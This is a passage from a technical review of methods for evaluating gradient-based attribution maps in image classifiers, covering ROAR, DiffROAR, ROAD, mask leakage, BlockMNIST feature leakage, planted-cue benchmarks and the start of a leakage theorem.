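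Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages without squaring, did not help. Removing 90% of the pixels in Birdsnap images according to its ranking lowered accuracy only from 66.65% to 65.02%. Squaring alone didn't explain the gains either, since squaring the plain maps made them only slightly better than a random ranking.

Hooker and colleagues noticed that the successful methods removed whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image. They left open why this happens and why it helps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that the shape of the removed region has a large effect by itself. On CUB-200, another collection of bird photographs, they compared two ways of removing 90% of the pixels without using any information about a network. Removing random pixels left accuracy at 61.95%, but removing one randomly placed rectangle left it at 5.33%.

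They then blurred existing attribution maps, either with a Gaussian filter or by replacing each score with the largest in its 3×3 neighbourhood. They tested each filter in 81 comparisons, across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal fractions. The Gaussian filter lowered the retrained network's accuracy in 76 comparisons and the 3×3 filter in 74, although many of the differences were small. Across the unblurred maps, smoothness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy.

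Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. Song and colleagues also prove that a map can lose all such information and still get a better ROAR score. In their example, an image consists of two random bits and the label equals the first bit. An attribution method ranks higher whichever bit the model relies on, which is sometimes the first and sometimes the second. Every map is then replaced with one that always ranks the first bit higher. The new map gets a perfect score because removing the first bit destroys all information about the label, but it no longer depends on the model.

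The new map in this example is right about the data, since the first bit is the informative one. Blurring may work similarly in photographs. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so removing one loses little, and a map that marks the whole region may show better where the information is. SmoothGrad-Squared would then be useful for finding informative regions, but that would not show that it is faithful to the network.

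Scattered random pixels are also too weak a baseline for maps that mark solid regions. Random regions of a similar shape would be fairer. The removal results also call for caution because the ranking of methods changed when Hooker and colleagues kept the top tenth of pixels instead of removing them. SmoothGrad-Squared did best in the removal test, but keeping only its top tenth gave 63.25% accuracy on ImageNet, no better than keeping a random tenth. On all three datasets, its accuracy was lower than with the top tenth by plain signed gradient.

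### The sign issue

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* that negative scores are the main reason respected methods look so bad under ROAR. A pixel can have a negative score for the predicted class because it is evidence for another class. Such a pixel is often very informative, but it stays in the image when pixels are deleted from the top of a signed ranking.

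Handwritten digits show how this helps the new network. A 7 contains a stroke that looks like a 1. In a picture of a 7, that stroke may have a negative score, because it makes the picture look more like a 1, so it survives the deletion. In a picture of a 1, the same stroke has a positive score and is deleted. After the deletion, only the 7s still contain the stroke, so it is a better clue than it was in the original images, and the new network can learn that it indicates a 7.

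Cai and colleagues prove a version of this for features that several classes share. The proof relies on an approximation, and the result fails if the feature is very rare in the class that keeps it. But the argument seems sound for ordinary shared features such as digit strokes.

A feature that raises a class's logit can still lower its probability. Suppose that without the hump, an image has a logit of 2 for camel and 1 for cow, which gives camel a probability of 73%. If the hump adds 1 to the camel logit and 2 to the cow logit, both become 3 and the probability of camel falls to 50%. The hump would then get a negative score for camel. This problem disappears if the experimenter differentiates the logit instead of the probability, as Simonyan and colleagues did, but logits can still have negative gradients for other reasons.

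### Keeping pixels and fine-tuning

One remedy is to rank by absolute value. Another, which Cai and colleagues prefer, is to keep the top-ranked pixels, erase the rest and retrain, in which case a good ranking should give high accuracy. Hooker and colleagues had tried this test and judged it poor at distinguishing methods because the accuracies were so similar. Cai and colleagues argue that the removal test seemed to distinguish methods better only because it included both signed rankings, which suffer from the sign issue, and squared rankings, which don't.

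They compared plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (larger photographs in ten classes). When they removed the 90% of pixels ranked highest, all three methods did worse than random on all three datasets, consistent with the ROAR results. When they instead kept only the top 10%, Integrated Gradients did best on all three datasets. On STL-10 it gave 71.99% accuracy, compared with 60.19% for random pixels and 60.42% for plain gradients.

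On CIFAR-10, the plain gradient did slightly better with its bottom tenth of pixels (74.05%) than with its top tenth (72.58%), and both beat a random tenth (63.34%). The 2018 ImageNet figures show the same pattern. The sign of a plain gradient seems to give almost no information about which pixels are useful.

Retraining a large network many times takes a lot of compute, so Cai and colleagues also propose keep and fine-tune (KAFT), which briefly trains the original network on a sample of the masked images. The version that needs the least compute trains only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into logits. The researchers paired this version with one that removes pixels in order of absolute score and also trains only the last layer. The table gives the accuracy (%) with a tenth of the pixels left. In each pair, the first number is for keeping the top pixels and should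 be higher than for a random ranking. The second is for removing them and should be lower.

| Dataset | Random | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 32.87 | 59.15 / 22.07 | 74.22 / 23.05 | 96.47 / 11.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.12 | 19.81 / 20.04 | 23.89 / 20.30 | 31.57 / 19.65 |
| STL-10 | 15.30 | 19.23 / 13.20 | 19.59 / 14.50 | 36.26 / 13.16 |

Across all fractions from 10% to 90%, only Integrated Gradients had both curves clearly separated from random in all three tests. Its advantage on MNIST may come partly from the multiplier (x − x′), which tends to keep the black background out of the top tenth. Ranking pixels by brightness alone would do the same.

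The success did not carry over to every large network. On ImageNet with half the pixels left, ResNet-50 reached 38.11% accuracy when the pixels were chosen at random, 50.13% when the top half by Integrated Gradients was kept, and 20.94% when that half was removed. The corresponding figures for Swin, a transformer network, were 45.39%, 52.03% and 47.98%, so removing the half ranked most important reduced Swin's accuracy slightly less than removing a random half.

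Cai and colleagues suggest two explanations. The straight path from the baseline to the image may run mostly through a region where the output is saturated, or the effects of different pixels may cancel along it. For example, with the function (x₁ − x₂)², the two inputs are equal all along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so both derivatives are zero there and both inputs score zero, although changing either one alone would change the output. With half the pixels kept, adding noise along the path raised accuracy to 68.54%, which fits this explanation.

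One reason to be careful with these tests is that Cai and colleagues treat the high rank of Integrated Gradients as evidence that their tests work, because theory favours that method. This is partly circular if the tests are meant to check whether the theory holds in practice.

Adjusting only the last layer also leaves much of the problem that retraining was meant to solve. With a random tenth of the pixels left, ResNet-50 scores 0.5% on ImageNet without retraining, about 13% after last-layer tuning and 63.53% after full retraining. The figures come from two papers with slightly different set-ups, but those differences are too small to explain the gap. Most of the fall in accuracy in the last-layer test therefore still occurs because the network performs poorly on unfamiliar images.

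### DiffROAR

Shah and colleagues wanted to test Assumption (A) directly, so they compared the top of the ranking with the bottom. Let A be an attribution method and k the share of the input to keep. PredPower(top k) is the best accuracy that a network of a given architecture can reach when it sees only the top-ranked k of each image, with everything else set to zero. PredPower(bottom k) is the same for the bottom-ranked k. The researchers estimate both by retraining, and define

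DiffROAR(A, k) = PredPower(top k) − PredPower(bottom k)

Suppose a network trained on the highest-ranked 20% of each photograph reaches 70% accuracy, and one trained on the lowest-ranked 20% reaches 76%. DiffROAR is then −6 percentage points, so the features with the largest gradients were less useful than those with the smallest. Reversing the ranking would give +6. A random ranking has an expected score of zero, as does any ranking at k = 100%, where both networks are trained on the whole image.

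The researchers ranked coordinates by the absolute value of the gradient and averaged over five runs. They treated the colour channels separately, so a pixel could lose its red value but keep its blue one. Their second baseline used the weights of a linear model, which give the same ranking for every image.

The results for standard models varied considerably. On SVHN (house numbers cropped from street photographs), simple fully connected networks had positive scores at every k below 100%. On Fashion MNIST, similar networks did about as well as the random and linear baselines. ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet-10 (a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes) had negative scores when k was below about 40%, while adversarially trained versions of the same networks had positive scores.

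The scores stayed negative when the researchers changed the learning rate and other training settings, and when they differentiated the loss instead of the logit. The scores depended more on the architecture. At k = 20%, DenseNet-121 scored about −5 points, Inception v3 about +2 and VGG-11 about +1. The claim that standard models "grossly violate" Assumption (A) fits some networks better than others, since several score close to a random ranking.

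The sign issue can't explain the negative DiffROAR scores, because DiffROAR ranks features by gradient magnitude, which puts large negative gradients at the top. Shah and colleagues also tried a signed ranking, multiplying each gradient by the sign of its input. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this did better than the unsigned ranking when k was below 50%. If informative features had negative attributions that put them at the bottom of the signed ranking, it should have done worse.

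Negative DiffROAR scores and the finding that squared gradients slightly beat random on ImageNet can both be true. Cai and colleagues have a similar removal result for ResNet-50, where removing the half of the pixels with the largest absolute gradients cut accuracy to 27.70%, compared with 38.11% for a random half. Apart from the differences in data and procedure, the two tests make different comparisons. A removal test measures whether the low-ranked pixels are less useful than random ones, while DiffROAR measures whether they are less useful than the high-ranked ones. Both the high-ranked and the low-ranked pixels can be less useful than a random sample, because a random sample covers the whole image. If the high-ranked pixels are the least useful of the three, the ranking beats random in the removal test and still has a negative DiffROAR score.

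### Redundant features

Because ROAR retrains the network, a faithful map can fail the test when an image contains the same information twice. Suppose that in some dataset the sand and the animal's shape each identify a camel perfectly, and that a network uses only the sand. A faithful map ranks the sand first. ROAR deletes the sand, but the new network learns to use the shape, so accuracy stays the same and the map fails.

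If the experimenter keeps the sand and erases the rest, accuracy stays high, so a map that ranks the sand first passes. A map that ranks the camel's shape first would also pass, even though the network ignores the shape. DiffROAR would give both maps a score of zero, because either clue alone is enough to identify the camel.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend removing several fractions, since accuracy should drop sharply once every copy of the information is gone. This helps only if following the ranking removes every copy before the whole image is gone. Redundancy seems to be common in photographs, since in their own experiment a random tenth of the pixels was enough for 63.53% accuracy on ImageNet.

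Perfect redundancy pushes DiffROAR towards zero but can't make it negative. The score is negative only when the bottom-ranked features are more useful to a new network than the top-ranked ones. This could happen even with a faithful map, if the original network relied on the weaker of two clues. For example, if the sand identifies 90% of the camels and the shape identifies 95%, a faithful map of a network that learned only about the sand would rank the sand above the more informative shape.

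### What the shape of the mask reveals

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) warned that a retrained network can use the positions of the erased pixels as an extra clue. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, worked out how much this matters. In their example, a network must classify whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object and the experimenter erases it, but the retrained network can still classify the image by which side has the hole.

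They describe the problem using mutual information, I(a; b), which measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels are missing and x′ the image after the experimenter has filled the holes. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left-hand side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second term is the information in the mask itself. The last term can cancel the second, but it is zero if the network can work out the mask from the filled image. With a constant fill colour, the network nearly always can. A small network that Rong and colleagues trained to spot the filled pixels made almost no mistakes.

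They then trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, which show where pixels were removed but contain no pixel values. On CIFAR-10, the network reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, compared with about 85% with the full images.

Leakage may partly explain why attribution methods scored worse than a random ranking in ROAR. A random mask contains no information about the class, but a mask from an attribution method may show the object's outline. The outline raises the new network's accuracy, which counts against the method. In keep-and-retrain tests, leakage helps the method instead, because higher accuracy means a better score. Integrated Gradients could therefore have done well in Cai and colleagues' retraining experiments partly because its masks revealed the digit or object.

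DiffROAR is only partly protected from leakage of class information through the masks. At k = 50%, the top and bottom masks are complements, so they contain the same information about the class. At smaller values of k they can contain different amounts, and the negative scores for ResNets all lie below about 40%. Shah and colleagues filled the gaps on CIFAR-10 with random noise instead of zeros and got the same results. That does not rule out leakage, since a network can probably learn to recognise noise-filled gaps as well as black ones.

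### ROAD

Rong and colleagues propose ROAD ("remove and debias"), which fills in the removed pixels so that the network can't easily detect them. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If some neighbours are also missing, the program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that the network can't recognise a filled pixel by its exact relation to its neighbours.

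They compared eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 in two tests, one removing the highest-ranked pixels first and the other the lowest-ranked. When they filled the removed pixels with a constant and retrained the model, the two tests' rankings of the methods had a rank correlation of −0.01. The smoothed version of Integrated Gradients was the worst of its family in one test and the best in the other, as one would expect from a method whose masks reveal the class. With the new fill, the correlation rose to 0.61, and the smoothed version came first in its family in both tests.

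The new fill also keeps the images closer to the original network's training data, so ROAD skips retraining. The rankings of attribution methods with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were removed first. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of more than an hour.

The rankings are similar, but some of the accuracies differ widely. For smoothed Integrated Gradients with the top 10% of pixels removed, the original network scored 67.66% and a retrained one 69.72%. With 90% removed, the scores were 24.55% and 60.37%. The interpolated images are similar enough to the original network's training data when a few pixels are missing, but not when most are missing.

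Agreement between two tests also doesn't prove that either is right, because both may favour the same kind of map. When Song and colleagues repeated their blurring experiment with ROAD, the Gaussian filter improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons and the 3×3 filter in 76. ROAD reduces leakage but still favours smooth maps. It also depends on neighbouring values being similar, so it works only for images, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out.

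### The original network and the retrained one

A more basic difficulty with all the tests that use full retraining is that the map describes one network while the accuracy is measured on another. Hooker and colleagues accept this but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network. *GANMEX* (2020) treats ROAR more as an indicator of whether a method finds the dataset's key features than as a measure of a particular model.

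Shah and colleagues say the major limitation of both ROAR and DiffROAR is the assumption that the retrained networks learn the same features as the original network. They support this assumption by citing research showing that networks with the same architecture tend to learn similar features. But that tendency is less reassuring when the training data change, because masking removes some features and the new network has to rely on those that remain.

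A small example shows how far apart the two can be. Let z and η be independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and let the label be the sign of z. There are three features:

x₁ = 0.2z + η, x₂ = 0.1z + η, x₃ = η

Each also has a tiny amount of its own noise. The best linear model computes x₁ − x₃, which cancels η and leaves 0.2z. Its gradient is (1, 0, −1), so judged by gradient magnitude, x₁ and x₃ are equally important and x₂ doesn't matter.

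If the experimenter sets x₃ to zero, the model is left with 0.2z + η, and its accuracy falls from nearly 100% to about 56%. A retrained model computes x₁ − x₂ instead and gets nearly everything right again. ROAR therefore penalises a ranking that puts x₃ high. Such a ranking is a poor guide to the label, because x₃ alone contains no information about z, but it correctly describes the original model, which relies on x₃.

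The same thing happens in the artificial dataset that Hooker and colleagues used to show the need for retraining. Its sixteen features share a source of noise, and the fitted model uses the twelve uninformative features to help cancel it. Deleting those features without retraining lowered accuracy because the model did rely on them. Retraining correctly identified which features contain information about the label, but the test without retraining was better at identifying which features the original model used.

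DiffROAR therefore mainly tests the version of Assumption (A) about label information. The negative scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 are evidence against that version, although leakage may have contributed to them. They are much weaker evidence about what the original ResNets rely on, because a network that reacted strongly to uninformative coordinates would have a negative score even if its gradient map described it perfectly. Shah and colleagues concede that experiments on real photographs can't settle the question, because nobody knows in advance which pixels carry the information.

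## Tests on data where the informative features are known

Researchers can avoid the main weakness of removal tests by building datasets in which they choose where to put the information about the label. If they put all of it in one part of each image, and a network trained on those images nearly always classifies new ones correctly, the network must be using that part. A good attribution map should then mark it.

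### BlockMNIST

Shah and colleagues built such a dataset, BlockMNIST, from the MNIST digits. Each image has two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other, in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other, the null block, contains a square pattern of straight lines that carries no information about the label. The design copies two properties of ordinary photographs: objects appear in different places, and backgrounds contain edges and other simple patterns also found in objects.

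Networks trained on BlockMNIST were 99.99% accurate on new images. Setting every pixel in the null block to zero left the predictions unchanged for almost every image. Under Assumption (A), the gradients should therefore be large on the digit and small on the null block.

In standard models, the gradient maps highlighted both blocks. This happened in a simple fully connected network and a ResNet-18, and again when the researchers used 2s and 4s, 3s and 7s, or all ten digits.

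BlockMNIST-Top is identical to BlockMNIST except that the digit is always on top. Standard models trained on it had gradient maps that highlighted the digit and left the null block almost blank.

The null block looks the same in both datasets but has large gradients only in BlockMNIST, so its lines can't be the cause. The only difference is where the digits lie in the other images. The gradient map for one image also highlights places where the informative feature lies in other images, which Shah and colleagues call feature leakage. Their evidence also suggests that the poor maps aren't left over from the random weights a network starts with. On four ordinary image datasets, gradients were at least ten times larger after training than before, and the two were uncorrelated.

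To measure leakage, the researchers calculated what share of the pixels with the largest gradients in each image fell in the null block. A random ranking would put half of them there, because the blocks are the same size. The share was much higher for standard models trained on BlockMNIST than for standard models trained on BlockMNIST-Top or for robust models. Because the measure records only where the pixels are, a map that traced the null block's own lines would get the same score as one that showed a faint digit there. The argument for leakage therefore depends on comparing the two datasets.

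Five other attribution methods had the same problem: Integrated Gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion, which covers one small patch of the image at a time and records how the output changes. On BlockMNIST, all five highlighted both blocks, though LRP sometimes highlighted only the null block. On BlockMNIST-Top, they highlighted only the digit, except that LRP still highlighted the null block for the ResNet-18. These results are based on example maps.

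The occlusion result is surprising, because occlusion uses no derivatives and blanking the whole null block hardly ever changed a prediction. The occlusion maps suggest that the logits did respond to the null block, which is possible because a logit can change a good deal without changing the predicted class.

### Whether leakage is an error

A network trained to recognise a digit in either block must be able to respond to strokes in both. If the digit is at the bottom, drawing part of a 0 at the top would probably change the logit, and the gradient at the top measures this kind of change. A network trained on BlockMNIST-Top doesn't need to respond to the bottom block. Shah and colleagues found that such networks were about 55% accurate when the digit was at the bottom, compared with 50% for guessing. The blank bottom block in their gradient maps was therefore accurate.

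So the maps may accurately show the model's sensitivity on both datasets. Shah and colleagues accept that leakage seems natural in hindsight, but argue that it misleads people, because a user who sees the null block highlighted will conclude that its lines mattered to the prediction. That seems right, since most users want to know what contributed to the prediction, not what the model is sensitive to.

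Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that a network can legitimately base a decision on the absence of a cue. Suppose that positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom. The network could label an image negative because it has no watermark at the top, and a map that highlighted the empty top edge would then be correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore count attribution as misplaced only if it falls outside every region where a cue can appear. In BlockMNIST, those regions are the two blocks, which make up the whole image, so highlighting the null block isn't an error by this standard.

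Blanking the null block doesn't test whether the network relies on the absence of a digit there, because a black block doesn't contain a digit either. A better check would be to put a 1 in the null block of an image of a 0. If the logit changed a lot, that would show that the network's output depends on what is in that region, even though it doesn't depend on the lines usually there.

In BlockMNIST, large gradients fall on pixels that contain no information about the label. This is strong evidence against the version of Assumption (A) that concerns such information, but weaker evidence that gradients describe the network incorrectly. Shah and colleagues also prove that leakage occurs in a simplified version of the dataset.

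### Objects pasted into scenes

Plain gradients look better in an earlier benchmark. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They made 1,000 images for each combination, so the object does not predict the scene. They trained one ResNet-50 to classify the object and another to classify the scene.

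Removing the objects and restoring the scenery behind them reduced the object network's accuracy to 9.7%, about the level of chance, so that network needed the objects. The scene network did not need them, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%.

Yang and Kim scored the maps in three ways, one of which was to compare the two networks' maps of the same image. The object should get more attribution in the map from the network trained to classify it. Grad-CAM showed the clearest contrast between the networks of the heat maps tested, and plain gradients showed little.

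Another score uses only the scene network. It compares a region's attribution when it contains the pasted object with its attribution when it contains the original scenery. The object should get less, because it is less useful. Grad-CAM and plain gradients were right most often.

For the third score, Yang and Kim added a picture of a dog to a scene and adjusted its pixels until the network's logits were almost the same with and without it, while keeping the dog easy to see. They then checked whether the average attribution in that region changed by less than 10%. Most methods gave the region much more attribution in over 80% of the images once the dog was added. The exceptions were Grad-CAM and plain gradients. Methods that multiply by the input, such as Integrated Gradients, are especially likely to fail this test because the dog's pixel values enter the product directly.

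These results are compatible with those from BlockMNIST. A map passes the second test if the object gets even slightly less attribution than the scenery it covers, so it can pass while still highlighting the object. The third test requires only that the attribution stay about the same, however high it was. BlockMNIST requires an uninformative region to be blank, but neither of these tests does.

Yang and Kim also varied how much a scene-classification network relied on dogs by changing how many scenes contained them. When only the bamboo forests contained dogs, removing the dogs reduced accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When all ten scenes contained dogs, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's attribution to the dog closely followed this difference, whereas the attribution from plain gradients changed much less. This is a serious weakness for users who want to compare how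 much different networks rely on a feature.

### Grids of photographs

Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, combined four ImageNet photographs into a two-by-two grid. They computed an attribution map for the class of one photograph and measured what share of the positive attribution fell in that photograph's cell. A perfect map would score 1, and a map that spread its attribution evenly would score 0.25. They used only photographs the network classified with at least 99% confidence, and computed 2,000 maps per method.

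When the network processed the grid as a single image, all the methods based on input gradients did poorly. Positive scores were almost as likely to fall outside the correct cell as inside it. However, the other three photographs also affected the logit, so this doesn't prove that the maps were wrong. In one grid with two breeds of dog in opposite corners, features of one dog influenced the logit for the other's breed.

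The researchers therefore ran a second test in which each photograph went through the network separately and had its own classifier, so the other three could not affect its logit. Plain gradients and their variants were now nearly perfect. Grad-CAM did worse than before because it averages the gradients over the whole grid. When two corners contained the same class, it marked both, although only one could affect the logit.

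This is the clearest success for plain gradients in any of these benchmarks, though a narrow one. If an input has no connection to an output, the derivative is exactly zero, so the result follows from the definition. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't show whether a method correctly ranks the pixels within a photograph that does affect the logit.

They also found that much of Grad-CAM's good reputation on grids comes from the layer where people apply it. Grad-CAM normally explains only the last part of the network, and Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did about as well when applied to the same late layer. Blurring the ordinary Integrated Gradients maps with a very wide filter made them better than Grad-CAM at its usual layer. The unblurred maps mix positive and negative scores, and averaging over a wide area shows which sign is more common there.

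### Planted cues in bird photographs

Planting a cue in an image doesn't guarantee that a network will use it, because the original image may already contain enough information. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by relabelling photographs of pairs of similar bird species by coin toss, so that the bird no longer predicted the label. They then altered only the images with a positive label, by adding a watermark, blurring the outer part, dimming the centre, or adding a vertical stripe of shifted colours or random pixels. A network that does much better than 50% on new images must be using the alteration.

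They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks in this way, and 70% of them were more than 95% accurate. For each image, they calculated the share of attribution that fell in the region R where the alteration could appear:

Σ |sᵢ| over the pixels in R ÷ Σ |sᵢ| over all pixels

where sᵢ is the score of pixel i. This share should be close to 1. None of the five methods they tested, which included plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, came close consistently. The best was SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributes on average across many combinations of features. They used a version that computes this from gradients. On average it put 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image, where an even spread would have put 40%.

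The maps revealed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. In most of them, attribution on the altered region also failed to increase as the network became more accurate during training, although the network must have been relying on that region more. Plain gradients partly succeeded in one test, in which Zhou and colleagues made the birds informative again by restoring some of the original labels. The share of attribution on the watermark stayed within the range they had worked out in advance, but only for images that had a watermark.

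The share can be low for a noisy map even when the map ranks the pixels correctly. Suppose the altered region covers 10% of an image, and its pixels score on average three times as high as the others. The region then gets 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%, of the attribution. Yet if the scores are fairly even within the region and outside it, every pixel in the top tenth of the ranking lies inside the region. A low share shows that a heat map is cluttered, which matters to anyone who looks at it, but Assumption (A) is about the order of the pixels.

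### Cues that the user knows about

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, placed every bird in a dataset against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. A network trained on these images could tell skies from bamboo forests with 97% accuracy when shown backgrounds without animals, so it had learned to use the background.

The researchers compared each map with an ideal mask that put all the attribution on the background and none on the animal. On SSIM, the similarity measure used in the weight test, plain gradients scored 0.62 and random noise scored almost zero. Twelve of the other fourteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The two exceptions were SmoothGrad-Squared (0.063) and VarGrad (0.075), which had done by far the best when Hooker and colleagues removed pixels and retrained the model.

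The researchers also used a different mask, which weighted the background by each method's own map of that background without an animal. With this mask, VarGrad scored highest, at 0.98, and plain gradients scored 0.83. A method can score well here mostly by giving similar maps with and without the animal, so a high score is weak evidence that the map is correct.

Zhou and colleagues also dispute the ideal mask. They trained a network on the same dataset and found that it could reach high accuracy from either the animals alone or the backgrounds alone. If the original network used both, a correct map would put some attribution on the animal. They add that a background with a dog-shaped hole still shows that there was a dog. The 97% result shows that the network could use the background, but not that it used only the background.

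People made limited use of the maps even when the maps marked the background. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 participants how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for sale, on a scale from 1 to 5. With plain gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound network and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. Some participants still recommended the faulty network, although most said the maps had not highlighted what they expected.

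### Cues that the user does not suspect

In practice, a developer often doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. A network had to sort the hand X-rays by age group. They added a cue to one class in the training data: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

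They added the cue to images that a network had not assigned to the class linked to the cue. If the network then assigned more than 85% of those images to that class, they counted it as dependent on the cue. For normal networks, the figure had to be below 10%. The table gives the average SSIM for the tag, in the order hands, knees, dogs.

| Comparison | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
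| Tag-dependent network's map of a tagged image, against a mask of the tag | 0.65, 0.51, 0.71 | 0.81, 0.76, 0.88 |
| Normal network's map of a tagged image, against a mask of the tag | 0.56, 0.42, 0.76 | 0.61, 0.63, 0.81 |
| The two networks' maps of an untagged image, against each other | 0.37, 0.32, 0.42 | 0.75, 0.66, 0.64 |

Scores should be high in the first row and low in the second. For plain gradients, the gap on the X-rays is only about 0.09. On the dog photographs the gap is reversed, with the normal network's maps matching the tag better than those of the network that relied on the tag. A developer who saw these maps could easily reject a sound network.

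The last row covers a developer who has only untagged images. Guided backpropagation gave similar maps for both networks, so the developer would see no sign of the problem. The plain gradient maps differed more, but this is hard to interpret because gradients are noisy and two separately trained networks would probably give different maps anyway. A map also can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. The paper advises practitioners to test images that contain the suspected cue and to compute the map for the class linked to it, which they can do only if they already suspect a particular cue. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the cue was known.

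The paper also reports a 200-participant study that tested SmoothGrad but not plain gradients. Participants gave a cue-dependent network a median rating of 3 out of 5 when they saw SmoothGrad maps, whether or not they had been warned about possible cues, and 4 when they saw no explanation. The maps made people slightly more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also from 2022, proposes a measure that can compare very different kinds of explanation. It argues, more hopefully, that some of them may be effective at detecting unknown cues. The two papers disagree partly about measurement. SSIM compares how two maps look, but maps can differ in ways that reveal a cue without looking very different.

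### Doctors' outlines

A radiologist's outline of the disease seems to show which parts of a medical image are informative. Researchers can measure how much of an attribution map falls inside the outline, just as they compare maps of photographs with boxes drawn around objects.

A doctor's outline shows where the doctor sees disease, but the network may use something else. Adebayo and colleagues mention a hip-fracture detection network that relied on the type of scanner. A faithful map of that network should put much of its attribution outside the fracture, and would score badly against an outline of it. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes the opposite danger, in which people accept a map because it highlights the object they would have used. If a map marks a tumour, comparing it with the outline doesn't show whether it is a correct map of a network that uses the tumour or an incorrect map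 of a network that uses a hospital tag.

The 2026 breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues shows how far the two standards can diverge, although it did not test plain gradients and judged the location of the highlights by eye. In one example with a malignant tumour, every method that explains a particular class highlighted the tumour. Across the test set, the researchers also removed parts of the scans in the order each method gave and measured the model's average remaining confidence. Lower confidence means a more faithful map. Grad-CAM scored 0.336, a random order scored 0.512, and GMAR, one of the methods that had highlighted the tumour, scored about 0.445, which is closer to the random order than to Grad-CAM.

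The comparison is limited because it sets one example against an average over 116 scans, of which the network classified only 57% correctly. But Poolpol and colleagues give good reasons to expect such gaps. A map may overlap with a tumour because of the structure of the image, how the scan was processed or a built-in tendency of the network, even if the network's decision depended on something else.

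Outlines are still useful when a map is meant to direct a doctor's attention to possible disease, because comparing the map with an outline directly measures how well it marks the disease. An outline can also help test faithfulness if other evidence has already shown that the network relies on the outlined region, as the coin-toss labels did for the altered regions in the bird photographs.

### From artificial images to natural ones

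Yang and Kim accept that a method that does well on their images may still fail on natural ones, but they argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too. This argument is reasonable for the test in which a pasted dog has almost no effect on the logits, because natural images also contain conspicuous objects that have little effect on a network's output.

It is less clear for BlockMNIST, which is simple but not necessarily easy for a gradient method. Its null block always sits where the digit appears in half of the other images, which is ideal for producing leakage. The position of objects also varies between natural photographs, so a map for a photograph of a camel might highlight a patch of sky where other photographs show a camel's head. But photographers tend to put the main object near the middle, and it is unknown how much leakage occurs then. Shah and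 colleagues suggest that leakage may explain the negative DiffROAR scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, but they measured leakage only on artificial images.

Planted cues are also simpler than natural ones. A watermark can appear in a known region of every positive image and in no negative one, whereas a network trained on natural photographs may combine hundreds of weak cues that overlap and partly duplicate each other. A method that finds the watermark might miss most of these weak cues.

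Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before using an attribution method on a real network, developers train another network that is guaranteed to rely on a known feature and check that the method highlights that feature. Doing this with their own data avoids much of the gap between artificial and natural images, but it still tests the method only on cues they thought to plant.

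## Mathematical reasons why gradients can mislead

Experiments with planted features show that gradient maps can mislead, but only for the networks and images tested. Proofs can show how general the problem is and what causes it. Much of the mathematics relies on the fact that a network's outputs on its data do not determine its gradients. A gradient also depends on how the network would respond to slightly different inputs, most of which never occur.

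### The leakage theorem

Shah and colleagues proved that leakage occurs in a simplified version of BlockMNIST. An input is a row of d blocks, each a short list of numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One block, chosen at random from the first half of the row, contains the signal, which is a fixed pattern u* multiplied by y. Every block also contains a little noise:

x = [ηg₁, ηg₂, …, yu* + ηgⱼ, …, ηg_d]

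The pattern u* has length 1, each g is a random vector of length at most 1, and the amount of noise η must be below 1/(10d). The second half of the row never contains signal.

The theorem covers a network with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, in the limit where that layer is infinitely wide. Chizat and Bach had already shown that if gradient descent on such a network converges, it converges to a max-margin classifier. Among all networks with the same total weight, a max-margin classifier is one that gives the correct label the highest score on its worst input.

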